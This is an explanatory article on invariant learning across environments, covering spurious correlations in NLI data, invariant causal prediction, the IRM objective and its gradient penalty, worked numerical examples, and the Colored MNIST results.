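# Invariant learning across environments and its use in text classification

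## Spurious correlations, environments and the meaning of invariance

Invariant learning is a machine learning approach to training predictors that keep working when the data change. Ordinary training pools all the available examples and searches for whatever predicts the label best on average. Invariant learning groups the examples by the source, time or conditions they came from, and favours relationships between input and label that hold in every group. A relationship that has held under several different conditions is more likely to hold under new ones. The idea grew out of statistical research on causation. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) applied it to neural networks in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, whose training objective of the same name (IRM) remains its best-known form. Text classification, the task of giving a piece of text a label such as a topic or a sentiment, is a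 natural place to try invariant learning, because text classifiers often rely on words that correlate with the label only because of how the data happened to be collected.

### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

In natural language inference, for example, a classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Many such classifiers train on SNLI and MultiNLI, datasets built by giving crowd workers a premise and having them write one hypothesis of each kind. The quickest way to write a contradiction is often to negate something. One premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, and in the contradicting hypothesis she is "not taking money for any of her sticks".

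Such habits make many labels predictable from the hypothesis alone. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on hypotheses without their premises. It correctly labelled 67% of the SNLI test set and about 53% of MultiNLI, where always guessing the most common label scores about 35%. Words such as "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of contradiction. They then split the test sets by whether this classifier had labelled each example correctly. The best of three models given both premise and hypothesis scored 93.4% on the SNLI examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right and 72.7% on the rest.

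A cue can be rare but strong. *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019) reports that 58.4% of the SNLI examples with a negation are contradictions, compared with a third by chance, although only 3.3% of contradictions contain a negation. The correlation also depends on how people produced the text. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that negation is correlated with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text written under more natural conditions.

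A model does not necessarily use a correlation that is present in its training data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested separately whether correlations were present in MultiNLI and whether BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used pretrained language models, relied on them after training on it. In their sample of the training data, a hypothesis with a negation word was a contradiction 53% of the time. They had a language model rewrite such examples to remove the negation without changing the relation between the sentences, and the predicted probability of "contradiction" fell by 7.9 percentage points on average. This is an upper limit on the effect of negation alone, since a rewrite could also remove other cues. Another pattern, a word like "always" in the premise with a word like "never" in the hypothesis, multiplied the odds of contradiction by ten, compared with about three for negation,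 but the test did not show that either model relied on it.

A *spurious correlation* is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but is not expected to hold elsewhere. A *shortcut* is a feature that a model uses to exploit such a link.

Deciding which correlations will hold in other environments takes judgement. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) informally define a model as having a spurious correlation when it depends on something that an analyst thinks should not matter. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, gives the example "the pizza was amazing". Suppose that both "pizza" and "amazing" are correlated with positive reviews. It is easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" as a complaint. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the label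 unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" flips it. Word counts don't capture these differences, and Eisenstein concludes that any meaningful definition of spuriousness requires domain knowledge.

Negation is a harder case than pizza because it does bear on the answer. Removing "not" from the sentence about the sticks removes the contradiction. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that such partly relevant features are more common in language tasks than purely irrelevant ones. Deleting the feature would therefore do harm. Deleting examples may also do harm, because, as Gururangan and colleagues observed, removing every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word mostly in the other two classes, which creates a new artefact.

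### Environments, risk and the cost of shuffling

Invariant learning uses data to make part of the judgement that an analyst would otherwise make. Arjovsky and colleagues explain how with pictures of cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can do very well by sorting green from beige, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. This can happen even if the training set includes a few cows on beaches. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) describes how a model can reach zero training error by applying the colour rule to the majority and memorising each exception.

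Now suppose that the photographs come from two countries, and that 80% of the cows stand on grass in the first and 90% in the second. If camels are as common as cows and stand on sand just as often as cows stand on grass, a photograph with a green background shows a cow with probability 0.8 in the first country and 0.9 in the second. The animal's shape predicts the label equally well in both countries, so we can identify the background as the spurious feature by the change in its relationship to the label.

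If the two collections are merged in equal parts and shuffled, the figure is 0.85 throughout, and the merged data contain no trace of the original difference. Splitting them again at random does not recover it, because the figure is 0.85 in each half too. Shuffling is nonetheless standard practice, since most learning theory assumes that training and test examples come independently from one distribution, and shuffling makes that assumption true. The handwritten digits of the NIST collection came from different writers under different conditions. The makers of MNIST, the popular benchmark derived from it, mixed the writers so that the training and test sets would be alike. This made test scores comparable but discarded the record of what stays stable from one writer to the next. More generally, Lopez-Paz argues that probability is a property relative to a single distribution, while invariance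 is a property across several.

An *environment* is a set of examples collected under one condition, with its own joint distribution Pᵉ(X, Y) over inputs X and labels Y. For text, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, give the example of formal book reviews and informal tweets, where the task is the same but vocabulary, style and local biases differ. The *risk* of a predictor f in environment e is its expected loss there:

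Rᵉ(f) = 𝔼[ℓ(f(Xᵉ), Yᵉ)],

where ℓ measures how wrong a single prediction is. *Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) is the name for ordinary training. It pools the examples from all the training environments and picks the f with the lowest average loss. If the test data come from the same mixture, this is a sound policy, and using the green background is part of what makes it sound. The trouble starts when the mixture changes.

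To express that worry, Arjovsky and colleagues judge a predictor by its worst case. Its *out-of-distribution (OOD) risk* is

R_OOD(f) = max Rᵉ(f), over all e in ℰ_all,

where ℰ_all contains every possible environment for the problem, hypothetical ones included. Some limit on this set is necessary, since no predictor could cope with a world in which "amazing" came to mean "awful". They admit changes that leave the average value of the target, given its direct causes, as it was. Nobody can compute this maximum in practice, because the training data cover only a few of the environments. Invariant learning therefore rests on a bet that what is stable across the training environments is also stable across the rest.

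### Three properties called invariance

"Stable" can mean at least three things: that every environment has the same risk, the same best classifier, or the same distribution of features. The last two concern a *representation* Φ, the features a model computes from its input before a final classifier w turns them into a prediction.

A small regression problem from Arjovsky and colleagues distinguishes them. X₁ is Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance σ². The target Y is X₁ plus fresh noise, also with variance σ², and X₂ is Y plus noise with variance 1. X₁ therefore causes Y, which in turn causes X₂. The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20, and the loss is squared error. The table shows the results for four choices of feature, with each pair of numbers listing the first environment and then the second.

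| Feature Φ | Prediction | Risk | Best coefficient on Φ | Distribution of Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | X₁ | 10 / 20 | 1 / 1 | variance 10 / 20 |
| X₂ | X₂ | 1 / 1 | 0.952 / 0.976 | variance 21 / 41 |
| Sign of X₁ (+1 or −1) | 3 × sign | 13.9 / 27.6 | 2.52 / 3.57 | same in both |
| The constant 1 | 0 | 20 / 40 | 0 / 0 | same in both |

The best rule for predicting from X₁ is the same in both environments, even though the errors double from one to the other and X₁ becomes more spread out. Predicting from X₂ gives equal and far lower risks in the two environments, but the best coefficient changes. The sign of X₁ has the same distribution in both environments, since it is +1 half the time, but the best prediction given the sign differs.

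The small shift from 0.952 to 0.976 is the only sign in the training data of a dependence that can break. With both features available and equal amounts of data from each environment, ERM gives X₁ a weight of 1/16 and X₂ a weight of 15/16, and its risk is below 1 in both environments. But in an environment where X₂ is fixed at one million, that predictor's squared error is close to a trillion, while the rule "predict X₁" is unaffected. Among the predictors that Arjovsky and colleagues consider, this rule is the only one with a finite OOD risk.

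Equal risk is thus a poor guide when some environments are noisier than others. Tweets may be harder to label than book reviews, or one team of annotators may have been careless, and then even the right predictor makes more errors in one environment than in another. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) nevertheless builds a training method on equal risks, and calls a representation "equipredictive" if its relation to the label is the same in every environment.

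Matching the feature distributions is a common strategy in domain adaptation, the field concerned with carrying a model from one data source to another, where people often call the result an "invariant representation". It goes wrong when the classes change in frequency. Suppose that half the reviews in one source are positive and nine tenths in another. If the features have the same distribution in both, so do the predictions. A classifier that calls half of the first source positive must call half of the second positive too, and can be right on at most 60% of it. (Arjovsky and colleagues, who give this example in abstract form, put the ceiling at 20%, apparently a slip.)

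In the literature on IRM, "invariant" refers to the best classifier. A representation Φ elicits an *invariant predictor* across a set of environments if there is one classifier w on top of it that minimises the risk in all of them at once. For squared error and for cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification, Arjovsky and colleagues restate this as a condition on averages:

𝔼[Yᵉ | Φ(Xᵉ) = h] = 𝔼[Yᵉ′ | Φ(Xᵉ′) = h]

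for every pair of environments e and e′ and every feature value h that occurs in both. Lopez-Paz gives a compact version for cross-entropy, provided that w can be any function at all:

Y ⊥ E | Φ(X),

where E is a variable recording which environment an example came from. In words, the label is independent of the environment given the representation. Once the features are known, being told the source of a text adds nothing to what one can say about its label.

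Negation alone fails this test. If we know only that a pair of sentences contains a negation, learning that it came from SNLI raises the probability of contradiction to 58%, while learning that it came from more natural text does not. With squared error, the requirement is slightly weaker than full independence. In the regression example, Y varies more widely around X₁ when σ² is 20, so the environment still carries information about Y once X₁ is known, but that information does not change the best prediction. For a binary label, the two requirements are the same because the mean determines the whole distribution.

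The condition also depends on how common each class is. Grunenwald and colleagues show that when the label causes the text, a change in class proportions generally changes the best classifier, even if the kind of text in each class stays the same.

The constant in the last row of the table also passes the test. A representation that discards the whole input leaves only the overall average of Y to predict, and that average is zero in both environments. The constant's risk is twice that of X₁. The same thing happens in classification whenever the class proportions agree across environments. On balanced inference data, for example, a predictor that ignores both sentences and gives each label a probability of one third is invariant, but it is right only a third of the time. A predictor must therefore have low error as well as being invariant, so the IRM objective seeks the lowest total risk among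 invariant predictors.

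## Invariant causal prediction, the statistical origin of the idea

The search for one predictor that is best in every environment began in statistics, as a way to find causes. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced the method, *invariant causal prediction* (ICP), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015). ICP takes measured variables and data from several environments, and reports which variables are direct causes of a target Y. It relies on the fact that, in a causal system, the relation between Y and its direct causes stays the same when other parts of the system change.

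### Structural equations and interventions

A *structural equation model* describes how each variable in a system gets its value:

Xᵢ ← fᵢ(Pa(Xᵢ), Nᵢ).

Here Pa(Xᵢ) stands for the direct causes, or parents, of Xᵢ, and Nᵢ is random noise, independent of the noise in the other equations. The arrow replaces an equals sign because changing a parent changes Xᵢ, but changing Xᵢ does not change its parents. The three-variable example from the previous section is a model of this kind, in which X₁ is noise, Y is X₁ plus noise, and X₂ is Y plus noise.

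An *intervention* replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the rest unchanged. It might hold a variable at a fixed value, make its noise larger or change a coefficient. Each intervention produces a new environment. Fixing X₂ at one million, as in the previous section, leaves Y equal to X₁ plus the same noise. The distribution of Y given its parents depends only on Y's own equation, so it stays the same when the others change. This assumes that mechanisms in the world can change separately. The economist Trygve Haavelmo discussed this assumption in 1944 under the name "autonomy", and later writers also call it "modularity".

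Invariance is guaranteed only if the predictors include all the direct causes of Y. Suppose Y is X₁ + X₃ plus noise, and X₃ is c times X₁ plus noise. A regression of Y on X₁ alone has the coefficient 1 + c, which changes whenever c does. Invariance can also fail for indirect causes, since their relation to Y depends on intermediate equations that may change.

Interventions on Y itself need a separate rule, because nobody could predict Y if its equation could change arbitrarily. Peters and colleagues exclude them, so both the function and the noise distribution in Y's equation must stay fixed. Arjovsky and colleagues allow Y to become noisier from one environment to the next. They call an intervention *valid* if the causal graph still has no cycles, the average of Y given its parents is unchanged, and the variance of Y given its parents stays within a finite range.

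### Testing every subset

ICP works backwards from this property. It looks for sets of variables whose relation to Y is stable, knowing that the set of direct causes must be among them. In a linear model, the faster of the two versions that Peters and colleagues propose runs as follows:

1. Choose a subset S of the variables, regress Y on S using the data from all environments together, and compute the residuals (the prediction errors).
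2. Test whether the residuals have the same mean and variance in every environment. Reject S if the p-value is below a chosen level α, such as 0.05.
3. Do this for every subset, including the empty one, which predicts a constant.
4. Report the variables that belong to every subset that passed.

Invariant causal prediction does not require knowing which variables differ between environments or why, but the division into environments must not depend on Y or on anything that Y affects.

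One application used gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene varied more in the experiments than in undisturbed cells, so the empty set failed. The difference was no longer significant after accounting for the activity of a second gene, so the set containing only that second gene passed. Here, ICP returns the second gene if every set that passes contains it, and returns nothing otherwise.

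If S* is the true set of direct causes and Ŝ is the set that ICP reports, the guarantee is

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α.

The proof has two steps. First, a valid test lets S* pass with probability at least 1 − α. Second, if S* passes, the intersection of all passing sets cannot contain anything outside S*. The guarantee needs no correction for the many tests, because it depends only on S* passing its own test.

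ICP's guarantee protects against false causes but not missed ones, so an empty answer always satisfies it. With a single environment there is nothing to compare, so the empty set passes and ICP reports no causes. More environments can only enlarge the set of causes that ICP could identify with unlimited data. For linear Gaussian models, Peters and colleagues prove that separate interventions on every variable other than Y are enough to identify all the direct causes, as long as each intervention shifts its variable. Sometimes one intervention on the right parent is enough. In simulations by Arjovsky and colleagues with three environments, ICP rejected most variables as causes, so its errors were small for non-causal variables and large for causal ones.

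The guarantee also depends on a test whose actual error rate matches its stated one, and such a test is hard to build outside simple linear models. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, examined tests that assume no particular form for the relationship. Two natural designs wrongly rejected invariance 49% and 100% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

### The three-variable example

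In the original example, the noise in both X₁ and Y has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. This breaks ICP's assumption about Y, so we start with a milder version where the noise in Y stays at variance 10 and only the noise in X₁ changes. The table gives the regressions for both versions, with the first environment before the slash and the second after it.

| Predictors | Coefficients, only X₁ changes | Residual variance | Coefficients, X₁ and Y's noise change | Residual variance |
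|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 / 30 | – | 20 / 40 |
| X₁ | 1 / 1 | 10 / 10 | 1 / 1 | 10 / 20 |
| X₂ | 0.952 / 0.968 | 0.952 / 0.968 | 0.952 / 0.976 | 0.952 / 0.976 |
| X₁ and X₂ | (0.09, 0.91) / (0.09, 0.91) | 0.91 / 0.91 | (0.09, 0.91) / (0.05, 0.95) | 0.91 / 0.95 |

When only X₁ changes, two sets are invariant: {X₁} and {X₁, X₂}. Their intersection is {X₁}, the correct answer, but finding it takes a lot of data. Even a test that compares the slopes directly needs a few thousand examples from each environment to tell 0.952 from 0.968 reliably. With fewer examples, {X₂} is likely to pass too, and because {X₁} and {X₂} share no variables, ICP then reports no causes.

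In the original example, the residual variance differs between the two environments in every row, so given enough data, ICP rejects all four sets and has none left to intersect. Yet the regression on X₁ has a coefficient of 1 in both environments, so an invariant rule exists, but ICP's test is too strict to accept it.

Ordinary training misses this rule for a different reason. With squared error, any weighted average of the two environments gives the same regression as a single environment whose noise variance s is between 10 and 20. The best weights are 1/(s + 1) on X₁ and s/(s + 1) on X₂. Pooling equal amounts of data makes s = 15, which gives the weights of 1/16 and 15/16 from the previous section. The weight on X₂ is always at least 10/11, or about 0.91, however the environments are averaged.

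Worst-case training, which minimises the largest risk among the training environments, does no better. The noisier environment always has the larger risk here, so the result is the regression for s = 20, which puts a weight of 0.95 on X₂. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, solutions of worst-case training are stationary points of some weighted average of the environments' risks, even when a separate baseline is subtracted from each risk.

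Matching feature distributions rules out the right answer because the variance of X₁ doubles. A linear feature aX₁ + bX₂ has variance σ²[(a + b)² + b²] + b². This is the same for σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 only if a and b are both zero, so the only linear feature that meets the requirement is always zero and contains no information.

### Invariant sets larger than the set of causes

The set {X₁, X₂} passed in the milder version although X₂ is an effect of Y. Neither environment disturbed the equation for X₂, so the data contained no evidence against using it. Patel shows more generally that if the environments are varied enough to expose every effect of Y and every missing cause, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain all the direct causes and no effects. These sets may also contain irrelevant variables. The set of direct causes is therefore the smallest invariant set, but usually not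 the only one.

The smallest set may be a poor choice for someone who wants predictions rather than causes. Predicting from X₁ and X₂ together leaves a residual variance of 0.91, compared with 10 for X₁ alone, so there is no reason to leave X₂ out if nothing will disturb it. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, study this choice when people can react to the predictor. In their example, an insurer predicts claims from a car's safety features and its colour. A driver who adds safety features lowers both the premium and the risk, while one who picks another colour may lower only the premium. Kühne and colleagues recommend the *stable blanket*, an invariant set that keeps informative effects of Y unless someone can manipulate them, directly or through another effect. They prove that it predicts at least as well as the direct causes alone for two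 common kinds of driver objective.

### Replacing the tests with a penalty

Later work keeps the search for a stable set but replaces the accept-or-reject tests with a penalty. Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, choose the coefficients β that minimise

Σₑ 𝔼[(Yᵉ − βᵀXᵉ)²] + λ Σⱼ 1{βⱼ ≠ 0} Σₑ (𝔼[(Yᵉ − βᵀXᵉ) Xⱼᵉ])².

The first term is the total risk. The second penalizes the predictor when a variable with a nonzero coefficient is correlated with the prediction errors in any environment. Such a correlation means that a different coefficient would predict better in that environment, so the predictor is not optimal in every environment at once. The weight λ sets the strength of this penalty.

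This method can solve the original three-variable example because it doesn't require the errors to be equally large everywhere. The rule "predict X₁" has a total risk of 30 and no penalty. Every rule that uses X₂ has some penalty, but its total risk can be below 2, so λ has to be large, above about 160 by direct calculation. It has to be this large because the relation between X₂ and Y barely changes between the two environments. Fan and colleagues make the same point with cows and camels. A background that matches the animal 90% of the time in one environment and 60% in the other is easy to identify as spurious, but rates of 90% and 89% require a much larger λ and more data.

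They prove that two environments can be enough, provided that every set containing a spurious variable has different best coefficients in different environments. In favourable conditions, the estimation error then shrinks as fast as in ordinary linear regression. But the weaker requirement can fail to exclude a spurious variable. Let X₁ and the noise in Y each have variance 0.5, and let X₂ be half of Y plus noise in one environment and twice Y plus noise in the other, with noise of variance 1. The best coefficient for predicting Y from X₂ is 0.4 in both environments, so the penalty cannot distinguish X₂ from X₁. Neither can the total risk, which is the same for both variables. Given enough data, ICP would detect that the residual variance for X₂ is 0.8 in one environment and 0.2 in the other, but a method that allows the noise to change cannot use this evidence.

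Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning*, extend the approach to nonlinear relationships. One neural network predicts Y from a selection of the variables. For each environment, a second network is trained to predict the first one's errors from the same selection. The better it predicts them, the larger the penalty on the first network. To allow training by gradient methods, they replace the yes-or-no choice of each variable with a smooth approximation.

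### The cost of the search

A list of p variables has 2ᵖ subsets, which is about a million for 20 variables and more than 10³⁰ for 100. Peters and colleagues suggest stopping as soon as the empty set passes, limiting the number of causes in advance, or first shortening the list with an ordinary variable-selection method. If that first step can miss a cause with probability α, the guarantee weakens from 1 − α to 1 − 2α.

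No algorithm is likely to remove the difficulty in general. In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) consider a linear problem with two environments, in which all variances and covariances are known exactly, and ask only whether some non-empty set of variables has the same non-zero regression coefficients in both. They translate any logical formula of a standard type into such a problem, so that the invariant sets correspond to the ways of making the formula true. Deciding whether an invariant set exists is therefore NP-hard. A fast method for it would give fast methods for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which most computer scientists think impossible. The problem remains hard even when the data are sufficient to determine the right answer.

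Accepting an approximate answer doesn't make the problem easier in the worst case. Sparse regression, which looks for a few relevant variables among many, is also hard to solve exactly, but fast approximations to it still predict well. Gu and colleagues show that no fast method can guarantee this for invariance unless P = NP. Particular problems may still be easy, and they propose a faster estimator for some of them. It penalises each variable according to how much its contribution varies across environments, examining only small sets of other variables. A moderate penalty also keeps some of the predictive value of unstable features. If the background matches the animal in 95% of photographs in one environment and 70% in the other, ignoring the background protects against a reversal but loses accuracy wherever the match stays above 50%.

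Searching for combinations of variables instead of subsets does not avoid the problem either. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) construct data in which exhaustive search finds the invariant combination from a moderate number of examples, but any fast method that found it would contradict the assumption that a related problem is computationally hard. They also find that the variety of the environments matters more than their number. In one setting, the number of examples needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference between environments.

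Text poses a more basic problem, because it comes with no list of candidate causes. Each word could be treated as a variable, but its effect on the label depends on the words around it. The "not" in the sentence about bamboo sticks produces a contradiction only because the premise describes a woman selling them. Arjovsky and colleagues make a similar point about images, where the causal relationships are between the objects shown, not between pixels. An invariant relationship may appear only after someone has found the right variables. Lopez-Paz gives an example from relativity, in which observers in relative motion measure different lengths for the same object but agree on a certain combination of distance and time. IRM therefore learns a representation Φ from the raw input instead of selecting variables from a given list. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that with enough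 sufficiently varied training environments, the result is also invariant in all other environments.

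## The IRM objective and its gradient penalty

IRM turns the search for an invariant predictor into a training problem. Arjovsky and colleagues write it as a minimisation over the representation Φ and the classifier w together:

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to the condition that, in every training environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower risk than w.

The notation w ∘ Φ means applying Φ to the input and then w to the result. In the three-variable regression example, the only linear rules that meet the condition are "predict X₁" and "always predict zero". The IRM solution is "predict X₁" because it has the lower total risk.

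The condition is hard to handle because it contains a separate minimisation for each environment. Checking a single Φ means finding the best classifier in each environment and seeing whether one classifier is best in all of them. Improving Φ by gradient descent also requires knowing how those best classifiers would move if Φ changed slightly. A neural network takes thousands of such steps, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the problem with a simpler one, IRMv1:

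minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ] over Φ, with the gradient taken at w = 1.

In IRMv1, Φ outputs the prediction itself, and the classifier just multiplies it by 1. The penalty measures how quickly each environment's risk would change if that multiplier moved away from 1.

### From the constraint to a gradient penalty

The derivation begins by replacing the strict condition with a penalty λ·D(w, Φ, e), where D is some measure of how far w is from the best classifier in environment e. An obvious choice for D is the squared distance between w and that best classifier. For a linear classifier with squared error, the best classifier has an explicit formula:

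wᵉ = 𝔼[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹ 𝔼[ΦY].

Arjovsky and colleagues use the regression example to show why this distance makes a bad penalty. The representation has two features, X₁ and c·X₂, where c scales X₂, and w puts weight 1 on the first and 0 on the second. The representation is invariant at c = 0, so a useful penalty should fall as c approaches zero. But as c shrinks, the best classifier needs a larger weight on the second feature, and the distance grows without limit. At exactly c = 0 the second feature is always zero, so its weight no longer matters and the distance drops to zero. Strong regularisation of the regressions did not fix the problem.

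The remedy is to avoid the matrix inverse. The best linear classifier satisfies 𝔼[ΦΦᵀ]w = 𝔼[ΦY], known as the normal equations, so the penalty can measure how badly w violates them:

D(w, Φ, e) = ‖𝔼[ΦΦᵀ]w − 𝔼[ΦY]‖².

The table compares the two penalties in the environment with σ² = 10.

| c | Squared distance to the best classifier | Violation of the normal equations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 100 |
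| 0.1 | 83.5 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 8,265 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The new penalty falls smoothly to zero, but rescaling can shrink it without making the predictor more invariant. Halving every feature and doubling w leaves all predictions and risks unchanged but cuts the penalty to a quarter of its value. Repeating this drives the penalty toward zero.

Fixing w closes the loophole. This costs nothing in principle, because any invertible transformation in the classifier can move into the representation instead. The classifier could even be (1, 0, …, 0), which reads only the first feature and ignores the rest, since Φ can compute the whole prediction and put it there. Arjovsky and colleagues make this precise for linear predictors f(x) = vᵀx. Such a predictor is invariant for some choice of representation if and only if

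vᵀ∇Rᵉ(v) = 0 in every environment.

The left-hand side is the rate at which the risk changes when all the weights in v are scaled up by the same factor. A linear predictor therefore satisfies the condition if rescaling its output would not reduce the risk in any environment.

In the regression example, the rule "predict X₁" passes because rescaling X₁ would not lower the risk in either environment, although adding some X₂ would lower it in both. ERM's weights, 1/16 on X₁ and 15/16 on X₂, fail. As their output is scaled up, the risk's rate of change is +0.59 in the environment with σ² = 10, where a smaller output would be better, and −0.59 in the one with σ² = 20, where a larger output would be better.

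For squared error, the violation of the normal equations is proportional to the derivative of the risk with respect to w. IRMv1 bases its general penalty on this derivative, which also exists for other losses, including cross-entropy. If a model has several outputs, such as one score for each of the three labels in natural language inference, the same number w multiplies them all.

The penalty tests only the scale of the output, which makes it easy to compute but weaker than the original condition. A representation that always outputs zero has no penalty, even if the average label differs between environments, in which case the zero predictor is not invariant. The risk term usually rules this predictor out, but *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) identifies other non-invariant predictors that neither term rules out. The objective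 is also non-convex. With linear predictors and squared error, the weights that have zero penalty in one environment form an ellipsoid through zero. The weights that have zero penalty in every environment form the intersection of these ellipsoids, which can consist of separate pieces, so the outcome of training depends on where it starts.

### A worked example

A classification problem with two binary features shows how the penalty and the risk trade off. The label is positive half the time. The true feature matches the label 75% of the time in both environments, while the shortcut feature matches it 80% of the time in the first environment and 90% in the second.

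Consider a predictor that uses only one feature. It outputs a *logit*, a score that the logistic function converts into a probability. The logit is θ when the feature points to the positive label and −θ when it points to the negative one, so the predictor gives the indicated label a probability of q = 1/(1 + e^−θ). If the feature agrees with the label a fraction pₑ of the time in environment e, the derivative in the penalty is

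θ(q − pₑ).

It is positive if the predictor is overconfident in that environment and negative if it is underconfident.

With equal amounts of data from the two environments, the shortcut agrees with the label 85% of the time overall. The best predictor from the shortcut alone therefore has q = 0.85, so θ = 1.735. The best multiplier for its output would be 0.80 in the first environment, where it is overconfident, and 1.27 in the second, where it is underconfident. The best predictor from the true feature has q = 0.75 and θ = 1.099, and its confidence is right in both environments. Risks in the table are cross-entropy losses in nats (natural logarithms).

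| | Shortcut | True feature |
|---|---|---|
| Risk in each environment | 0.509 / 0.336 | 0.562 / 0.562 |
| Summed risk | 0.845 | 1.125 |
| Gradient in each environment | +0.087 / −0.087 | 0 / 0 |
| Summed squared gradients | 0.0150 | 0 |

The shortcut's risk is lower by 0.279, so the true feature has the lower objective of the two only if λ exceeds 0.279/0.0150, or about 18.6. As with the penalty of Fan and colleagues, the threshold rises as the environments become more alike. If the shortcut agreed with the label 84% and 86% of the time in the two environments, its gradients would be a fifth as large, and λ would have to exceed about 464.

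The comparison leaves out predictors that mix the two features, and ERM would choose one of those. If the two features make their errors independently, ERM adds a logit of 1.099 for the true feature to one of 1.735 for the shortcut. This mixture has a summed risk of 0.709 and gradients of only ±0.058, so the true feature alone has a lower penalized objective only if λ exceeds about 62. Even then, the best predictor keeps a little of the shortcut, because adding a small shortcut weight to the true feature lowers the risk in proportion to the weight but raises the penalty only in proportion to its square. For large λ the remaining weight is roughly 177/λ, or about 0.02 when λ is 10,000.

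ERM's mixture follows the shortcut whenever the two features disagree, because 1.735 is larger than 1.099. Kamath and colleagues analyze the same two features with squared error. If the shortcut's agreement with the label falls from 80% or 90% to 10%, the ERM predictor is wrong 90% of the time. Its loss is 0.985, compared with 0.375 for the predictor based on the true feature and 0.5 for one that always outputs zero.

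### The training loop

Training usually uses small random batches of examples. The average loss on a batch is an unbiased estimate of the risk, but the square of a batch's gradient overestimates the penalty on average, because squaring prevents positive and negative errors from cancelling out. In the worked example, the gradient for the true feature is exactly zero, but the square of its estimate from 32 examples averages 0.0071, almost as much as the shortcut's actual penalty of 0.0075 in each environment.

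Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this bias by taking two separate batches from the same environment and multiplying their gradients. The errors in the two batches are independent, so they cancel on average and the expected product is the true squared gradient, though a single product can be negative.

The training loop repeats these steps:

1. Draw two batches from each environment and compute the outputs of Φ on them.
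2. Multiply the outputs by w = 1 and compute the average loss of each batch.
3. Differentiate each average loss with respect to w, and multiply the two derivatives to get the environment's penalty.
4. Add up the risks of all the environments and λ times their penalties.
5. Update Φ by gradient descent on this total, and leave w at 1.
6. After a set number of repetitions, raise λ to its final value.

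The penalty already contains a derivative, so step 5 needs second derivatives, which standard software computes automatically. Each batch must come from a single environment, because in evenly mixed data the shortcut's gradients of +0.087 and −0.087 would cancel and the penalty would be zero.

### Tests on regression and Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues first tested IRMv1 on larger versions of the regression example, in which X₁ and X₂ each have ten dimensions. Some versions include a hidden common cause. In others, every input mixes causes and effects of Y, so a search over subsets of the inputs cannot isolate the causes, but a learned representation can undo the mixing. With three training environments, IRMv1 estimated the weights most accurately in all eight versions, and in most of them its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's.

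Arjovsky and colleagues' main test on a neural network was Colored MNIST, now the standard example for IRM. It is an image version of the worked example, in which a handwritten digit's shape is the true feature and its colour is the shortcut. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other, then flipped 25% of the labels at random. They coloured each image red or green to match its label after the flipping, but reversed the colour for 20% of the images in one training environment, 10% in the other, and 90% in the test environment.

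The label noise limits any predictor based on shape to 75% accuracy, which makes colour the better guide in both training environments. Without the noise, shape would predict the label perfectly, and minimising the training error would already favour shape.

The first version of the paper gives these accuracies:

| Predictor | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
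| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant predictor | 75% | 75% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |

A rule that used only colour would score 85% in training and 10% in the test, so the ERM network comes close to such a rule. IRM's accuracy is about 17 points lower than ERM's in training and about 50 points higher in the test environment. Its test accuracy is still six points below that of the greyscale network, an oracle whose input contains no colour. A 2020 revision of the paper gives slightly different figures, with test accuracies of 14.6% for ERM and 66.1% for IRM.

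Arjovsky and colleagues also checked the invariance directly by plotting, for each environment, how often the label is positive at each value of the network's output. The curves were closer together for IRM than for ERM but still diverged at extreme outputs. The researchers suspect that too few examples fall there for training to detect small differences.

The IRM result depends on settings that Arjovsky and colleagues chose using the test data. Their paper does not explain the choice, but Kamath and colleagues describe it. The ERM settings were arbitrary. For IRM, Arjovsky and colleagues trained networks with randomly drawn settings and kept the one whose lowest accuracy across the three environments, including the test environment, was highest. The search covered network size, the learning rate, the ordinary regularisation, the final value of λ (between 100 and 1,000,000) and the step at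 which λ rises to that value. The selected network had 390 units per hidden layer, and λ rose after 190 steps.

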